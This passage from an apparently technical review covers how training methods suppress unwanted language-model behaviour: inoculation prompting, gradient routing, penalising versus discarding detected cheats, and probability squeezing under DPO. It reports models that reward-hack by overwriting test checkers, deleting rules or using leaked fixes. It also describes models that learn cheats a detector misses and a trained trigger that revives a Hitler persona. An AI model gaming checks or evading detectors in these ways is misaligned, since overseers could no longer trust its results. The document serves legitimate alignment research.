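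Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate this idea with answers to mathematics questions that are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary SFT on these answers teaches a model both habits. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to each training prompt, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but almost always answered in English when prompted without the instruction. Using an instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals and kept the Spanish.

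They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. This fits how SFT works, since it pushes a token's logit up less when the token is already likely. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so training still pushes the model to learn them.

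Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programming answers that cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than after ordinary training. With two of the four prompts they tried, it also solved more than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and in use.

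Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the behaviour before training. This fits the explanation based on surprise. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour beforehand correlated with how well it suppressed the behaviour when used in training, at between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the programming experiment with Qwen-2-7B, no instruction produced any cheating before training, so the instructions couldn't be ranked this way.

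The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. The instruction also has to describe the behaviour closely enough. In a later experiment on subtler, more plausible cheats, a short request to cheat did little to prevent wider misbehaviour, but a long prompt adapted from the one used to generate the cheating examples worked.

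### When the label leaks

A model that has learned to misbehave after one instruction may also misbehave after similar ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Each question in the dataset includes an unusual formatting instruction, and each answer gives a harmless-looking biographical detail, such as Wagner being a favourite composer. After ordinary training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name with that instruction.

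The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time when tested with the instruction, but never or almost never without it. Other instructions also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. The instruction to be funny had no effect on some models, but made others call themselves Hitler up to 90% of the time.

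With a different training instruction, which asked for answers that a well-known person from the twentieth century might give, the persona leaked much less. Only very similar instructions brought it back. So the wording of the training instruction affects how far the behaviour spreads, but nobody can reliably predict the effect.

Two later papers offer part of an explanation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour also produce internal activity closer to what the training prompt produces. A sentence and its negation share their subject and most of their words, so they may well produce similar activity. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to avoid the problem by tying misbehaviour to an invented token instead of ordinary words. Prompts that negated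 the instruction, or replaced the token with English synonyms, still often produced misaligned answers.

Leaks seem to be smaller when the model trains on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When later given the same instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Harmless and opposite versions of the instruction had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs didn't substantially reduce the problem.

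Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production RL, where the model learns from its own outputs, and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues approximated that setting with SFT, so their experiments don't show how much leakage remains in Anthropic's models.

Diluting the bad data with good data has the same leakage problem, so leakage isn't a reason to prefer it. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. The model had in effect learned to treat the Python format as a label for misaligned answers, which nobody had intended.

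### Putting the behaviour in removable parameters

A developer can put the unwanted behaviour in parameters that are later deleted, rather than rely on a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) does this with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to an existing model. The adapter supplies the behaviour during training, much as an inoculation prompt would. After the adapter was removed, far fewer harmless prompts unexpectedly triggered the behaviour. A gated version preserved more of the wanted training but lost part of that advantage.

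Gradient routing goes further by letting the removable parameters learn the behaviour during the main training run. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted it to reward hacking. They freeze the original model and attach two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model generates a group of answers with both adapters switched on, and the usual reward applies to all of them, including cheats.
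2. A detector flags the cheats it can recognise.
3. An answer without a flag updates both adapters.
4. A flagged answer updates only the adapter that the developer will delete, at double strength.
5. In a separate set of tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat, the model practises with only the permanent adapter switched on.

At the end, the developer deletes the other adapter. The doubling in the fourth step makes up for the update that the permanent adapter doesn't get. Without the doubling, detected cheats would receive less reinforcement than undetected ones, and the detector would act like a penalty. The researchers also leave flagged answers out of the average reward when computing advantages, so that the weights on the permanent adapter's updates still sum to zero.

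A penalty makes a cheat earn more reward when the detector misses it, so training favours undetected cheats. Routing removes this advantage because detected and undetected cheats earn the same reward.

### The test on Qwen3-8B

Ward and colleagues tested this on a number puzzle. The model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each exactly once. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the program that checks the solution. It can therefore cheat by replacing the checker with one that accepts anything, deleting the checker's rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The detector caught every cheat of the first kind but none of the other two kinds.

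The RL runs started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned through SFT to cheat occasionally, which made the runs more consistent. The table shows how often each model cheated in any way.

| Training | Attempts with a cheat |
| --- | --- |
| Before RL | 4.7% |
| Penalty on detected cheats | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| Gradient routing, one adapter deleted | 1.6% |

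The penalty eliminated the cheats the detector could catch, but the model learned to delete the rule about the numbers instead. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the detector's reports would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

With routing, the model replaced the checker on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting one adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before RL. The run without routing shows that deleting an adapter isn't enough unless the flagged updates were routed to it.

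Inoculation prompting reduced cheating in the same test but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles. However, when the researchers made cheating impossible on half of the training puzzles, inoculation prompting did as well as routing. Routing's advantage may therefore depend on how much of the training environment rewards cheating.

The researchers also tested routing on planted verbal tics. In one of six small environments, a model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The detector missed "indeed". Training with a penalty taught the model to say "indeed" consistently, while routing largely suppressed both kinds of tic once the developer deleted the adapter. Across the six environments, routing produced less of the unwanted behaviour than penalties did,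 even when the detector caught only a tenth of the cases it could recognise.

A further experiment used SFT on multi-step coding tasks. Half of the examples contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then told Qwen3-32B to cheat on 99 new tasks. It cheated on about 30% both before training and after training on perfectly filtered data, but on none after routing. This suggests that routing weakened an existing tendency that filtering didn't change. Ward and colleagues caution that ignoring an instruction to cheat isn't necessarily desirable. Without that instruction, most methods produced little cheating, and the results didn't clearly favour routing.

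### How completely the behaviour separates

The detector missed many of the cheats in these experiments, and each missed cheat updated the permanent adapter as well. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the model still didn't learn much from them:

- In RL, a model that already earns its reward through detected cheats may rarely try other kinds. This is what happened in the number puzzle.
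- The removable adapter may make undetected cheats more likely too. They are then less surprising, so they produce smaller updates, as with an inoculation prompt.
- An undetected cheat may mostly strengthen features already present in the removable adapter, leaving the permanent one almost unchanged. Researchers call this absorption.

The evidence for absorption is mixed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found it in a small model trained on children's stories in two languages, one of which the researchers wanted to be able to remove. Even unlabelled text in that language mainly updated the removable parameters. But Ward and colleagues didn't see as strong a separation in exploratory tests with their small environments.

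Separation can fail if undetected cheats have little in common with detected ones, because the permanent adapter can then learn the undetected ones. In an arithmetic environment, swapping which words the detector could recognise left the model using the tics about 60% of the time after the other adapter was deleted. Useful skills can also be lost, because honest answers update both adapters and the developer deletes one of them. Models trained with routing often did worse at the intended task than models trained with penalties.

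Routing also can't help if the model stops producing honest answers. In a sorting task that strongly favoured cheating, the model cheated on every kind of prompt, so it had no correct answers to learn from. A penalty did slightly better there because it gave the model some incentive to try the real task.

There is little published evidence on models as large as those leading companies now deploy. Korbak and colleagues' models had 124 million parameters, and Li and colleagues' had about a billion. Ward and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters in RL and 32 billion in SFT, but the larger experiment had only one training run per method, and every RL task involved a single answer. They also used simple rules as detectors and deliberately chose environments in which penalties lead to undetected cheating. The 26% therefore shows how badly a penalty can fail, but doesn't measure how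 often penalties fail in practice. A developer with several detectors could use the more reliable ones for penalties and the others for routing.

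## Discarding and penalising compared in experiments

Few experiments compare discarding and penalising on the same behaviour in the same model. The most direct comparison uses the programming puzzles in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that tests its solutions. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended their smaller 2025 experiment, and discarding looked considerably worse in the longer runs.

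### With a perfect detector

In the 2025 experiment, the researchers identified cheats by also running every program against the real tests. They trained the model three times with each treatment, for 200 steps each time. Without treatment, it cheated on about 79% of new problems. A penalty that cancelled the reward for passing reduced this to about 0%, and discarding the cheats reduced it to 0.9%. To the researchers' surprise, both treatments left the model better at solving the problems than training without the loophole did.

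The 0.9% rate matters because cheating was slowly rising in those runs, even though the trainer discarded every cheat. The later experiment repeated each treatment ten times, for 400 steps each, and cheating broke out in four of the ten runs where the trainer discarded every cheat. The two results are compatible, because the earlier runs were half as long, and if each run has a 40% chance of an outbreak, three runs will all avoid one about 22% of the time.

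The explanation lies in what counted as a cheat. The trainer gave 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. Wong and colleagues called an answer a cheat only if it passed the overwritten test and would have failed the real one. For programs that compile, this gives five cases:

| Program | Reward | Discarded? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, leaves the test alone | 3.5 | No |
| Right, but also overwrites the test | 3.5 | No |
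| Wrong, passes by overwriting the test | 3.5 | Yes |
| Wrong, overwrites the test but fails anyway | 0.5 | No |
| Wrong, leaves the test alone | 0.5 | No |

A correct answer that also overwrote the test kept its full reward, so training kept reinforcing overwriting. In the failed run that the researchers describe in detail, most of the answers left in the batch were eventually ones that overwrote the test without meeting the definition of a cheat. Once a model overwrites the test in nearly every answer, most of its wrong answers are cheats.

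Discarding cheats can even create a link between overwriting the test and success. Suppose 20% of the model's programs are right, whether or not it overwrites the test. The cheats are the wrong programs that pass because the test was overwritten. If the trainer discards them, every remaining answer that overwrites the test is right, ignoring the few that fail their own test, compared with 20% of the others. The update therefore favours overwriting, although overwriting did not make those programs right. If the trainer instead keeps the cheats and scores them like any other wrong answer, 20% of answers earn the full reward with or without overwriting, so the link disappears.

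Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers before calculating the group's average reward. In the earlier example with three possible answers, this gave the cheat an expected push of zero, compared with −0.06 for keeping it and setting its reward to 0. By that calculation, discarding would also slowly reduce cheating, but the example treated the answers as separate, while in the experiment a correct program and a cheat could both contain the overwritten test.

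A detector that flagged every overwritten test, including those in correct programs, would remove this problem. For their later tasks, the researchers paired discarding with a deliberately oversensitive detector so that it would also catch many of the attempts.

### Removing cheats before reinforcement learning

Qwen3-4B discovered its cheat during RL, whereas Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied cheats that models learn earlier, from SFT examples. They built the number puzzle that Ward and colleagues later used to test gradient routing, and collected 16,000 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

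Six of the eight models that went straight to RL never learned to cheat. After SFT on the few contaminated examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had both been safe before, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during RL. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed close to zero.

The researchers then tried several treatments on Qwen2.5-7B. When they removed the cheats from the SFT data and ran the same RL, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other treatment. In separate runs, they left the cheats in the SFT data and penalised cheating during RL, lowering a cheat's reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. Honest performance recovered and kept improving.

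Even with the largest penalty, a cheat got a higher reward than an honest wrong answer, which got 0. But under GRPO, a cheat with a reward of 0.25 gets a negative weight once the group's average reward rises above 0.25, so the penalty becomes more effective as the model solves more puzzles. A cheat with a reward of 0.75 gets a negative weight only once the average rises above 0.75, which happens much later.

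The penalty also reduced cheating on new programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues had another model judge how many of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. With increasing penalties, the share fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on harder LeetCode problems. They don't report these figures for the model trained on filtered data, so the experiment doesn't show which treatment generalises better.

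The comparison also applies discarding and penalising at different points in training. The filter acted before the model had learned to cheat, while the penalty had to undo a habit learned during SFT. The result strongly supports filtering early, but it doesn't show that discarding cheats during RL would work as well. Wong and colleagues' four failed runs suggest that it might not.

An imperfect filter may still help. In a further test, the researchers trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating appeared later with 5% than with the higher shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share, compared with roughly half with 10% or 20%. But Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a rate of about 80% with every share, so a partial filter would only have delayed cheating in that model.

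Filtering and penalties also need different detectors. To filter the examples, a developer must check which solutions are really correct, but only once. A penalty needs a check on every answer during RL, though the check can be simpler. In this puzzle, a model can cheat only by changing parts of the files that it should leave alone, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect cheating. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where a developer can verify the examples, and a penalty otherwise.

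### When the detector makes mistakes

Wong and colleagues studied detector errors by reversing a random share of their perfect detector's results. They applied a penalty of 3 points, equal to the reward for passing. A cheating answer earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if not. An honest wrong answer normally earned 0.5, but a false alarm reduced that to −2.5.

With a detector that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average reward of 0.8. The researchers estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of the problems. With a penalty of this size, honest attempts earn more than cheating only if the model's solve rate is higher than the sum of the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate.

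| Detector accuracy | Average reward for cheating | Solve rate needed for honesty to pay better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5 | above 0% |
| 90% | 0.8 | above 20% |
| 70% | 1.4 | above 60% |
| 50% | 2.0 | impossible |

Qwen3-4B initially solved only about 20% of these problems, so at first even training with the 90% detector favoured honest answers only weakly. In the 2025 experiment, one of the three runs with a penalty and this detector ended in heavy cheating. Around step 50, a few cheats that the detector missed earned well above the average reward, and by step 100 cheats made up about 20% of the answers.

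With a detector that is 90% accurate, doubling the penalty makes honest attempts earn more reward than cheating at any solve rate. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed cheating more reliably, while light or infrequent ones didn't stop it at all. But a stronger penalty also takes away more reward with each false alarm. When they doubled the penalty and scaled it with the detector's score, so that nearly every answer lost some reward, 40% of the runs collapsed and the model gave only wrong answers. In the collapse they examined most closely, nearly all of the detector's flags were false alarms.

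Easier training problems reduced cheating without any change to the detector. On problems the model could solve 49% of the time at the start, 60% of untreated runs learned to cheat, compared with all untreated runs on the standard set. Cheating gains less over an honest attempt when honest attempts often succeed.

Missed cheats do more harm when the trainer discards the cheats it catches than when it penalises them. Penalised cheats lower the average reward for cheating, which partly offsets the reward for the missed ones. With discarding, only the missed cheats count, and they get the full reward. If the detector misses a tenth of the cheats in the three-answer example, discarding the rest before taking the average gives the cheat an expected push of +0.01, while setting their reward to 0 gives −0.04. Consistent with this, cheating in the 2025 experiments rose above 20% in four runs with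 discarding and one with a penalty, across all the detectors the researchers tried.

When the detector wrongly flags a good answer, discarding only wastes that answer, while penalising trains the model against it. At equal detector accuracy, the 2025 models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (uncertainty range 0.3 to 4.3). In one run, however, the detector came to flag more than half of the answers, and discarding them gave the few cheats it missed much more influence among the answers that remained.

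Discarding flagged answers can work even when the detector raises many false alarms. In the medical conversations, where the model earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, Wong and colleagues used a probe that flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers but also 48% of the others. Discarding everything it flagged and training on easier questions cut sycophancy by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Performance fell by about one point. Penalising answers flagged by a stricter probe had not reduced sycophancy, though that probe caught only 18% of the sycophantic answers. In a third task, where the model invented facts to make biographies look detailed, discarding did slightly worse than a penalty.

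Ward and colleagues also tried both treatments in their SFT experiment, where only a fifth of the cheats were labelled. After they dropped the labelled examples, 44% of the remaining examples were still cheats. Giving the labelled examples a negative weight worked better. The resulting model cheated on fewer than about 5% of 99 new tasks when not asked to cheat, while the model trained on the partly filtered data cheated more often. Penalising a few known cheats apparently made similar ones less likely too. But Ward and colleagues trained each model only once, and reported results for the best of several penalty strengths.

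Accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to how well a detector will work. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, simulated detectors with random errors did as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. Real detectors make systematic errors, and penalties can teach a model to misbehave in ways that the detector misses. Discarding doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Ward and colleagues' six small environments, discarding and penalising both nearly eliminated the cheats that the detector could recognise, but left high rates of the others.

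### When a penalty weakens the detector

Opryshko and colleagues found that discarding worked better than punishment in a different kind of RL. Their agents use repeated samples of stored past steps to learn to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. In one small grid world, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards but can collect an undeserved 5 points by stepping on a particular cell.

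The method checks any step whose reward differs from what the agent expected. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new step and one without. It then uses the original agent's current estimates to predict how well each copy would do. If learning from the step lowers the predicted result, the method rejects the step. The estimates come partly from earlier training without the faulty reward, so they can usually distinguish pushing the box from collecting the extra points.

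Discarding the rejected steps worked better than storing them with a large negative reward. The penalised steps discouraged the agent, but they also accumulated in the store that both copies learned from. Neither copy then readily picked up the bad behaviour, so comparing them no longer reliably showed whether a new step was harmful.

This result doesn't transfer directly to language models. The comparison used a tiny grid world, and its agents learned from old data, whereas Wong and colleagues' model learned from its own fresh answers. Their perfect detector also relied on a fixed set of tests, which training could not change. A probe is a closer parallel because it reads the internal activity of the model being trained. Wong and colleagues recommend discarding when the detector is a probe, since penalties made their probes less reliable as training went on.

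### How a large training run handles cheats

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how cheating was handled in an RL run for a model with about a trillion parameters. In many coding tasks, the model must fix a known bug in an open-source project, and it can cheat by finding the published fix online or in files left on the machine. Another model checks each group of attempts that contains both passes and failures. If it finds evidence that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, the trainer sets that attempt's reward to zero and recalculates the group's average reward and all the advantages.

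This is a penalty. Recalculating the average keeps the cheat's undeserved reward from counting against the honest attempts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) similarly recommends applying a penalty based on a model's internal activity before normalising the rewards, so that normalisation doesn't undo the penalty.

If the only attempts that passed were cheats, setting their reward to zero means every attempt in the group scores zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. This is most likely on very hard tasks, where the incentive to cheat is strongest. Scoring cheats below honest failures would still discourage cheating.

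Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. Xiaomi can't attribute this to the penalty alone, because it had also removed leaked solutions from the tasks, restricted network access and used another agent to search for remaining loopholes before training. Earlier training had also included examples in which the model recognised and corrected its own cheating. The figure excludes any cheats the grader failed to confirm.

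For smaller faults, such as a malformed request to a software tool, Xiaomi combines the two treatments. If the attempt succeeded, the trainer leaves the faulty tokens out of the update, so the model doesn't learn them along with the rest of the answer. If the attempt failed, the trainer penalises those tokens more heavily than the others. This avoids having to either reward a small mistake or reject a whole long attempt because of it.

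### Choosing a treatment

If the behaviour comes from SFT examples that a developer can check, it makes sense to remove those examples before training. That isn't possible when RL itself produces the behaviour, as it did with the overwritten tests. Two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models also began to cheat without seeing any examples of cheating, so a clean dataset probably wouldn't have protected them.

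During RL, discarding unwanted answers is risky if answers that still earn a reward can contain the same act, such as overwriting a test, unless the detector flags the act itself. Flagging the act is fairly easy for a verbal tic, because a word filter catches "goblin" in good and bad answers alike, but it is harder for sycophancy. A developer who can't identify related behaviours in advance has more reason to use a penalty.

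The detector's errors can reverse that choice. Penalising works better when the detector misses cases, while discarding works better when it raises false alarms or when training can weaken it. If the detector gives a score, a developer could penalise the clear cases and discard the doubtful ones, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

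## Where the probability goes when an output is pushed down

A penalty makes one output less likely without specifying what should replace it. For instance, the model trained by He and colleagues stopped giving the planted wrong answers but still got nearly every hinted question wrong. The damage depends on how long the penalty keeps lowering the output's probability and on which other outputs gain the lost probability.

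### A loss with no lowest value

The simplest penalty on an answer $y^-$ to prompt $x$ minimises the loss

$$L = \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

A log-probability has no lowest value, so training can keep reducing the loss by making the answer rarer, however rare it already is. Lowering the answer's probability from 1 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the loss by 6.9, and lowering it again to 1 in a million reduces the loss by another 6.9, though hardly any user would notice the second drop.

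It might seem that the gradient must explode as well. Measured against the probability itself, it does:

$$\frac{d \log \pi}{d \pi} = \frac{1}{\pi}$$

This slope is 100 at a probability of 1%, and a million at a probability of one in a million. But training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts the parameters, which determine the logits, and the gradient with respect to a token's own logit is

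$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - \pi_y$$

The push is 0.99 at a probability of 1% and never exceeds 1, so a single step against a rare token is not especially large. The problem is that the steps don't get smaller as training continues. Penalising a token moves $\pi_y$ towards 0, which keeps the push close to full strength, whereas rewarding a token moves $\pi_y$ towards 1 and the push fades. DPO's weights do shrink as the gap between the two answers grows, but they never reach zero.

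### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose again that a model is completing "The crash comes from a small …", now with probabilities of 0.70 for "bug", 0.20 for "error", 0.09 for "fault" and 0.01 for "goblin". If each token has a separate logit and the step size is 1, penalising a token lowers its logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other token's logit by that other token's probability. The table shows the results of penalising "goblin" once and, separately, "bug" once.

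| Token | Before | After penalising "goblin" | After penalising "bug" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bug | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| error | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| fault | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| goblin | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising "goblin" lowered its probability by only 0.008 but raised that of "bug" by 0.103. More than 90% of this gain came from "error" and "fault", both acceptable words. Their logits rose, but the logit of "bug" rose by much more, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. After five of these steps, "bug" had 99.2% of the probability and "error" had 0.6%. A developer who penalises a rare tic this way could end up with a model that overuses its most likely word instead.

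Penalising "bug" has a gentler effect. The other three words all gain probability, and about three quarters of what "bug" loses goes to "error", the next most likely word.

The softmax gradient gives a simple rule for small steps. If training penalises token $y$, another token $i$ gains only when

$$\pi_i + \pi_y > \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

The right-hand side, 0.538 here, is the chance that two independent samples would be the same token, so it is large when one token is much more likely than the rest. With "goblin" as the target, the left-hand side is 0.71 for "bug", 0.21 for "error" and 0.10 for "fault", so only "bug" gains. With "bug" as the target, it is at least 0.71 for every other word, so they all gain. Unpenalised tokens therefore lose the most probability when the penalised token is unlikely and another token is already dominant.

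### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) proved that, for a softmax classifier with fixed internal features, penalising an output always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely alternative. The less likely alternatives tend to lose probability, especially when the penalised output was already unlikely. They named this pattern the squeezing effect.

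Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in very simple models. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues trained a three-class classifier on class 0 for ten epochs (passes through the data), then penalised only class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability, and class 0 gained. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reproduced the effect without a language model, which suggests that it comes from the softmax rather than anything specific to text.

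Ren and Sutherland trained six small language models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on sets of 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, unrelated sentences and scrambled words. Almost all of these became less likely during DPO.

Ren and Sutherland then measured the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a bigger rise than SFT produced in the chosen answers (−130 to −90). But these tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. They suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

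Two further results fit their explanation. The longer they ran SFT before DPO, the faster the tracked answers lost probability once DPO began, which makes sense because SFT concentrates the model's probability on fewer outputs. The squeezing was also weaker when they included the rejected answers in SFT, so that these were no longer unlikely when DPO started to penalise them. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary model, as expected, since the other had just learned to imitate bad answers.

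### Fresh samples and stored answers

On-policy training reduces the problem because the model rarely samples an unlikely output. In the four-token example, it writes "goblin" once in 100 samples, so penalising the word has, on average, a hundredth of the effect shown in the table. The probability of "bug" would rise from 0.700 to about 0.701.

A fixed dataset removes this protection because many stored answers come from people or other models, and the model being trained may have given them a low probability from the start. Penalties on off-policy data therefore tend to fall on low-probability answers, where they do the most damage to other outputs.

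Sampling from the current model doesn't remove the risk entirely. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that penalties in RL still drive the model towards a narrow set of answers, because the likeliest alternatives gain the most. That seems too general, because Zhu and colleagues found that training only on wrong answers preserved variety. The four-token example can account for both claims, since penalising a rare token concentrates the distribution, while penalising the likeliest token spreads it out. Most sampled tokens are ones to which the model assigns high probability.

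Still, a long answer usually contains some unlikely tokens, and many RL algorithms penalise every token in a bad answer equally. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument to unlikely tokens and to unlikely whole answers.

The effect of a penalty also depends on which other outputs are likely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model has a few dominant continuations and almost no probability elsewhere, penalising one of them moves probability mainly to the others. If those are also wrong, the penalty mostly replaces one mistake with another, because a correct continuation with a tiny probability gains almost nothing.

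### Why the preferred answer can fall too

Training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers should help, because it specifies a replacement. If the trainer rewards "error" with the same weight as it penalises "goblin", the pushes on the other logits cancel. After one step of size 1, "error" has a probability of 0.407 and "bug" has fallen to 0.523. But the pushes cancel only if the two words follow the same text. Once two answers have diverged, the model predicts their words in different contexts, so a penalty can still squeeze the distribution in the rejected answer's context.

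The preferred token can lose probability even when the context is the same. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this with a training set of one prompt and one pair of tokens. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They ran DPO on this example after a round of SFT on the preferred tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

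| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Opposite or doubtful tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
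| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the probability often went to a token with the opposite meaning.

The reason lies in how a model computes its logits. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token has its own list of the same length, and the token's logit is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose, for illustration, that each list has only two numbers:

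- "Yes" is (1, 0).
- "No" is (−1, 0).
- "Never" is (−1.5, 0.5), a stronger form of "No".

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −0.5). A step of size 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +0.5, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Never" by −1. The loss falls because "No" rises by 0.5 relative to "Never". But "Yes" rises by 1 relative to "No", because "Never" acts as a stronger "No", and moving the hidden state away from it also moves it towards "Yes". Real models also update the tokens' own lists of numbers, which this example holds fixed.

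### How similar answers share an update

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem for whole answers. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g_l$ the gradient of the rejected answer's. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\right)$$

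$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is large, raising the chosen answer also raises the rejected one, and lowering the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

Suppose the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5. With $C = 1$, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 4. The gap between them grows by 3, which lowers the DPO loss even though the chosen answer has become less likely.

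If the lengths are the other way round, both answers become more likely, by 4 and 1. This is a more direct failure for a developer who wants to suppress the unwanted answer, because that answer becomes more likely even as the loss improves. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when training models to summarise Reddit posts. The rejected answer often had the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall.

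The gradients of two answers tend to have a larger inner product when the answers share more tokens. But at the tokens where the answers differ, the gradients may overlap very little or even point in opposite directions. The entanglement can therefore come largely from the shared text, which the developer never meant to change, so some remedies mask those tokens.

Razin and colleagues found that similarity in wording is a poor guide to which pairs cause trouble. They instead measured similarity with the model's hidden states. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers, their score is

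$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

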